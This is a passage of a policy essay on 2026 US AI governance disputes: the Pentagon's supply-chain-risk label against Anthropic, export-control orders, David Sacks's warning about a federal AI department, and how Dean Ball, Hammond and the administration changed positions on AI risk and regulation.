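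The label affects more than Anthropic's own contracts. Microsoft, for example, could no longer use Claude in its work for the Pentagon. When Ball spoke to Mounk, it was unclear whether contractors would also have to stop using Claude in the rest of their business. Reason took the broadest view, writing that the label would have forced Amazon, Google and Nvidia to cut ties with Anthropic. Anthropic sued, and the case was unresolved in late May.

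Michael told CNBC that the military had become dependent on a supplier "who wants to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". The case for his side is that a commander cannot have a contractor deciding during a battle which orders its software will follow, and that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Mounk also worried about private companies controlling technology that could affect national security.

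Those are good reasons to find another supplier, but they do not justify the label. It rests on a law about the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert military systems, and openly refusing to sell a service is not sabotage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, thought the Pentagon had acted "purely as punishment". Ball said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced "a desire to kill Anthropic".

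Ball is concerned about surveillance, which can give a government more power over its citizens without a new law. Officials usually need a warrant to wiretap someone, but they can buy personal data from companies and analyze it. Until recently, most people were protected because paying analysts to follow an ordinary family cost more than it was worth. Millions of AI agents could do the work for almost nothing. Ball compared government ownership of AI to government ownership of every bank, which would let officials see and control what each person spends.

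Three months after the misuse of the procurement law, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. This second incident weakens the defense that one misuse of a procurement law proves nothing about chip controls or counterintelligence, and that courts exist to correct such mistakes. Michael, meanwhile, became one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force.

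The record therefore supports the charge that powers created to counter China will also be used against other targets, but that does not mean the country should do without them. Congress could limit the supply-chain label to companies under foreign control, or require evidence of foreign direction before officials apply it to an American company. Ball took the title of *These Parchment Barriers* from James Madison, who doubted that written limits alone could restrain power. Madison's remedy was to have institutions check one another, which here would require a judge with access to the evidence and a Congress willing to hold hearings.

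Even Ball, a former White House adviser, did not seem to expect the law to hold the Pentagon back. Zvi quotes him warning people not to describe the label as the government "backing down" from worse threats, because that could encourage further action. His attempt to protect the company by avoiding offense to officials suggests that its legal protections are not working very well.

### Sacks and a federal AI department

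After Democrats won Congress, Sacks predicted, they would create "a federal department of AI" to review and approve frontier models. "You can't get a model released unless you address their concerns," he said on the *All-In* podcast, according to the news site Freedom Bunker (2026). He expected those concerns to include misinformation and dissenting opinions, and the result to be "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence".

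Part of Sacks's argument is plausible, because an agency that can block a model for being dangerous could use delays to make a lab change the model's politics. El-Sayed campaigned for a single agency that could inspect labs, block releases and order a shutdown. Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman made a similar criticism of the Sanders-Casar bill in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), calling such ideas "an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech". But Sacks offered no evidence that Democrats intend to use an agency this way, and a law could confine the agency to specific dangers such as biological weapons.

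Sacks's record weakens the warning. In June, the day after Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, he made the administration's case and said "the ball is in Anthropic's court". When access returned, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. Treasury Secretary Bessent had also helped plan a regulator to vet the safety of AI models, according to a July report that Freedom Bunker cites. And while Sacks was still Trump's AI adviser, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its ban on domestic surveillance.

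Sacks could reply that a temporary order about one flaw is much less dangerous than a permanent department. The difference is real, but an export law that lets a Republican commerce secretary withhold a model will also let a Democratic one do so. If he objects to officials deciding which models Americans may use, he should object to the order as well as the department.

R Street is more consistent, since its writers also criticized the June order and oppose public ownership of AI companies. The Washington Stand, a socially conservative outlet, is also more consistent. It warned Christians against giving "any administration, Republican or Democratic" such authority over AI, citing a 2013 Treasury inspector general's report on the tax agency's extra scrutiny of 292 conservative groups. A later report found that the agency had singled out left-leaning groups too, which strengthens the case for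 restraint.

### Who changed position, and why

Ball has changed his position more than once, usually in response to events. He moved closer to supporting frontier rules in 2024, when OpenAI released a model that reasoned better than he had expected. In the spring of 2026 he was arguing that a hostile AI system would fail to take over the world. Later that year, after the attack on Hugging Face, he wrote in *These Parchment Barriers* that people were right to worry about superintelligent AI that had escaped human control. He also criticized those who pretend that decentralization solves every problem.

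The two statements are compatible, because AI agents can do great harm without taking over the world. He changed his view of how seriously people should take the danger and named the event that had shown it, so he seems to have been responding to evidence. He had joined OpenAI between the two statements, but the company had little to gain from an employee drawing attention to its accident.

Ball's job matters more for other opinions, such as his criticism of the June 2 testing order. In *That Untravell'd World*, he said he had been thinking about joining a lab for a few months when OpenAI approached him, so he was probably already considering such a move when he criticized the order. But he distrusted concentrated government power before then.

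Ball's views on lawsuits are harder to reconcile. In 2025 he proposed protecting certified labs from many suits over their customers' crimes, yet he told Mounk that liability is one of the two incentives that make early AI laws unnecessary. These positions are consistent only if private auditors would make labs about as careful as the threat of lawsuits does, which nobody has tested.

Hammond has become more confident about the technology and less specific about what to do. In 2023 he wanted the largest training runs done in government data centers. In his November 2026 announcement, he wrote that frontier models could make discoveries worthy of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, in an afternoon for a few hundred dollars. He added that they could work in teams for weeks and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades. These are much better reasons for concern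 than any available in 2023, when by his account chatbots struggled with arithmetic.

Hammond concluded that superintelligence demands "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations", a phrase he took from the physicist Philip Anderson, but the announcement proposes no law. It neither repeats nor withdraws his plan for government data centers, and it does not explain why stronger evidence of danger should lead to a less detailed answer. An announcement of a new name is an odd place for a legislative program, so these omissions are not a contradiction. But Hammond once listed the kinds of training that companies should not do on their own, and readers cannot tell from the announcement whether he still holds that view.

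The administration's position changed the most. In March 2026 Ball told Mounk that the administration considered AI a normal technology and rejected comparisons with nuclear weapons, which made its treatment of Anthropic even more confusing to him. After Mythos showed what a model could do to ordinary software, the White House ordered classified tests, and by October it had a Super Intelligence Force. Trump was still calling the risk a hoax two weeks before he signed the Accord. New evidence can explain the tests and the Force, but not why Trump dismissed the danger in the same month that he asked companies to guard against it.
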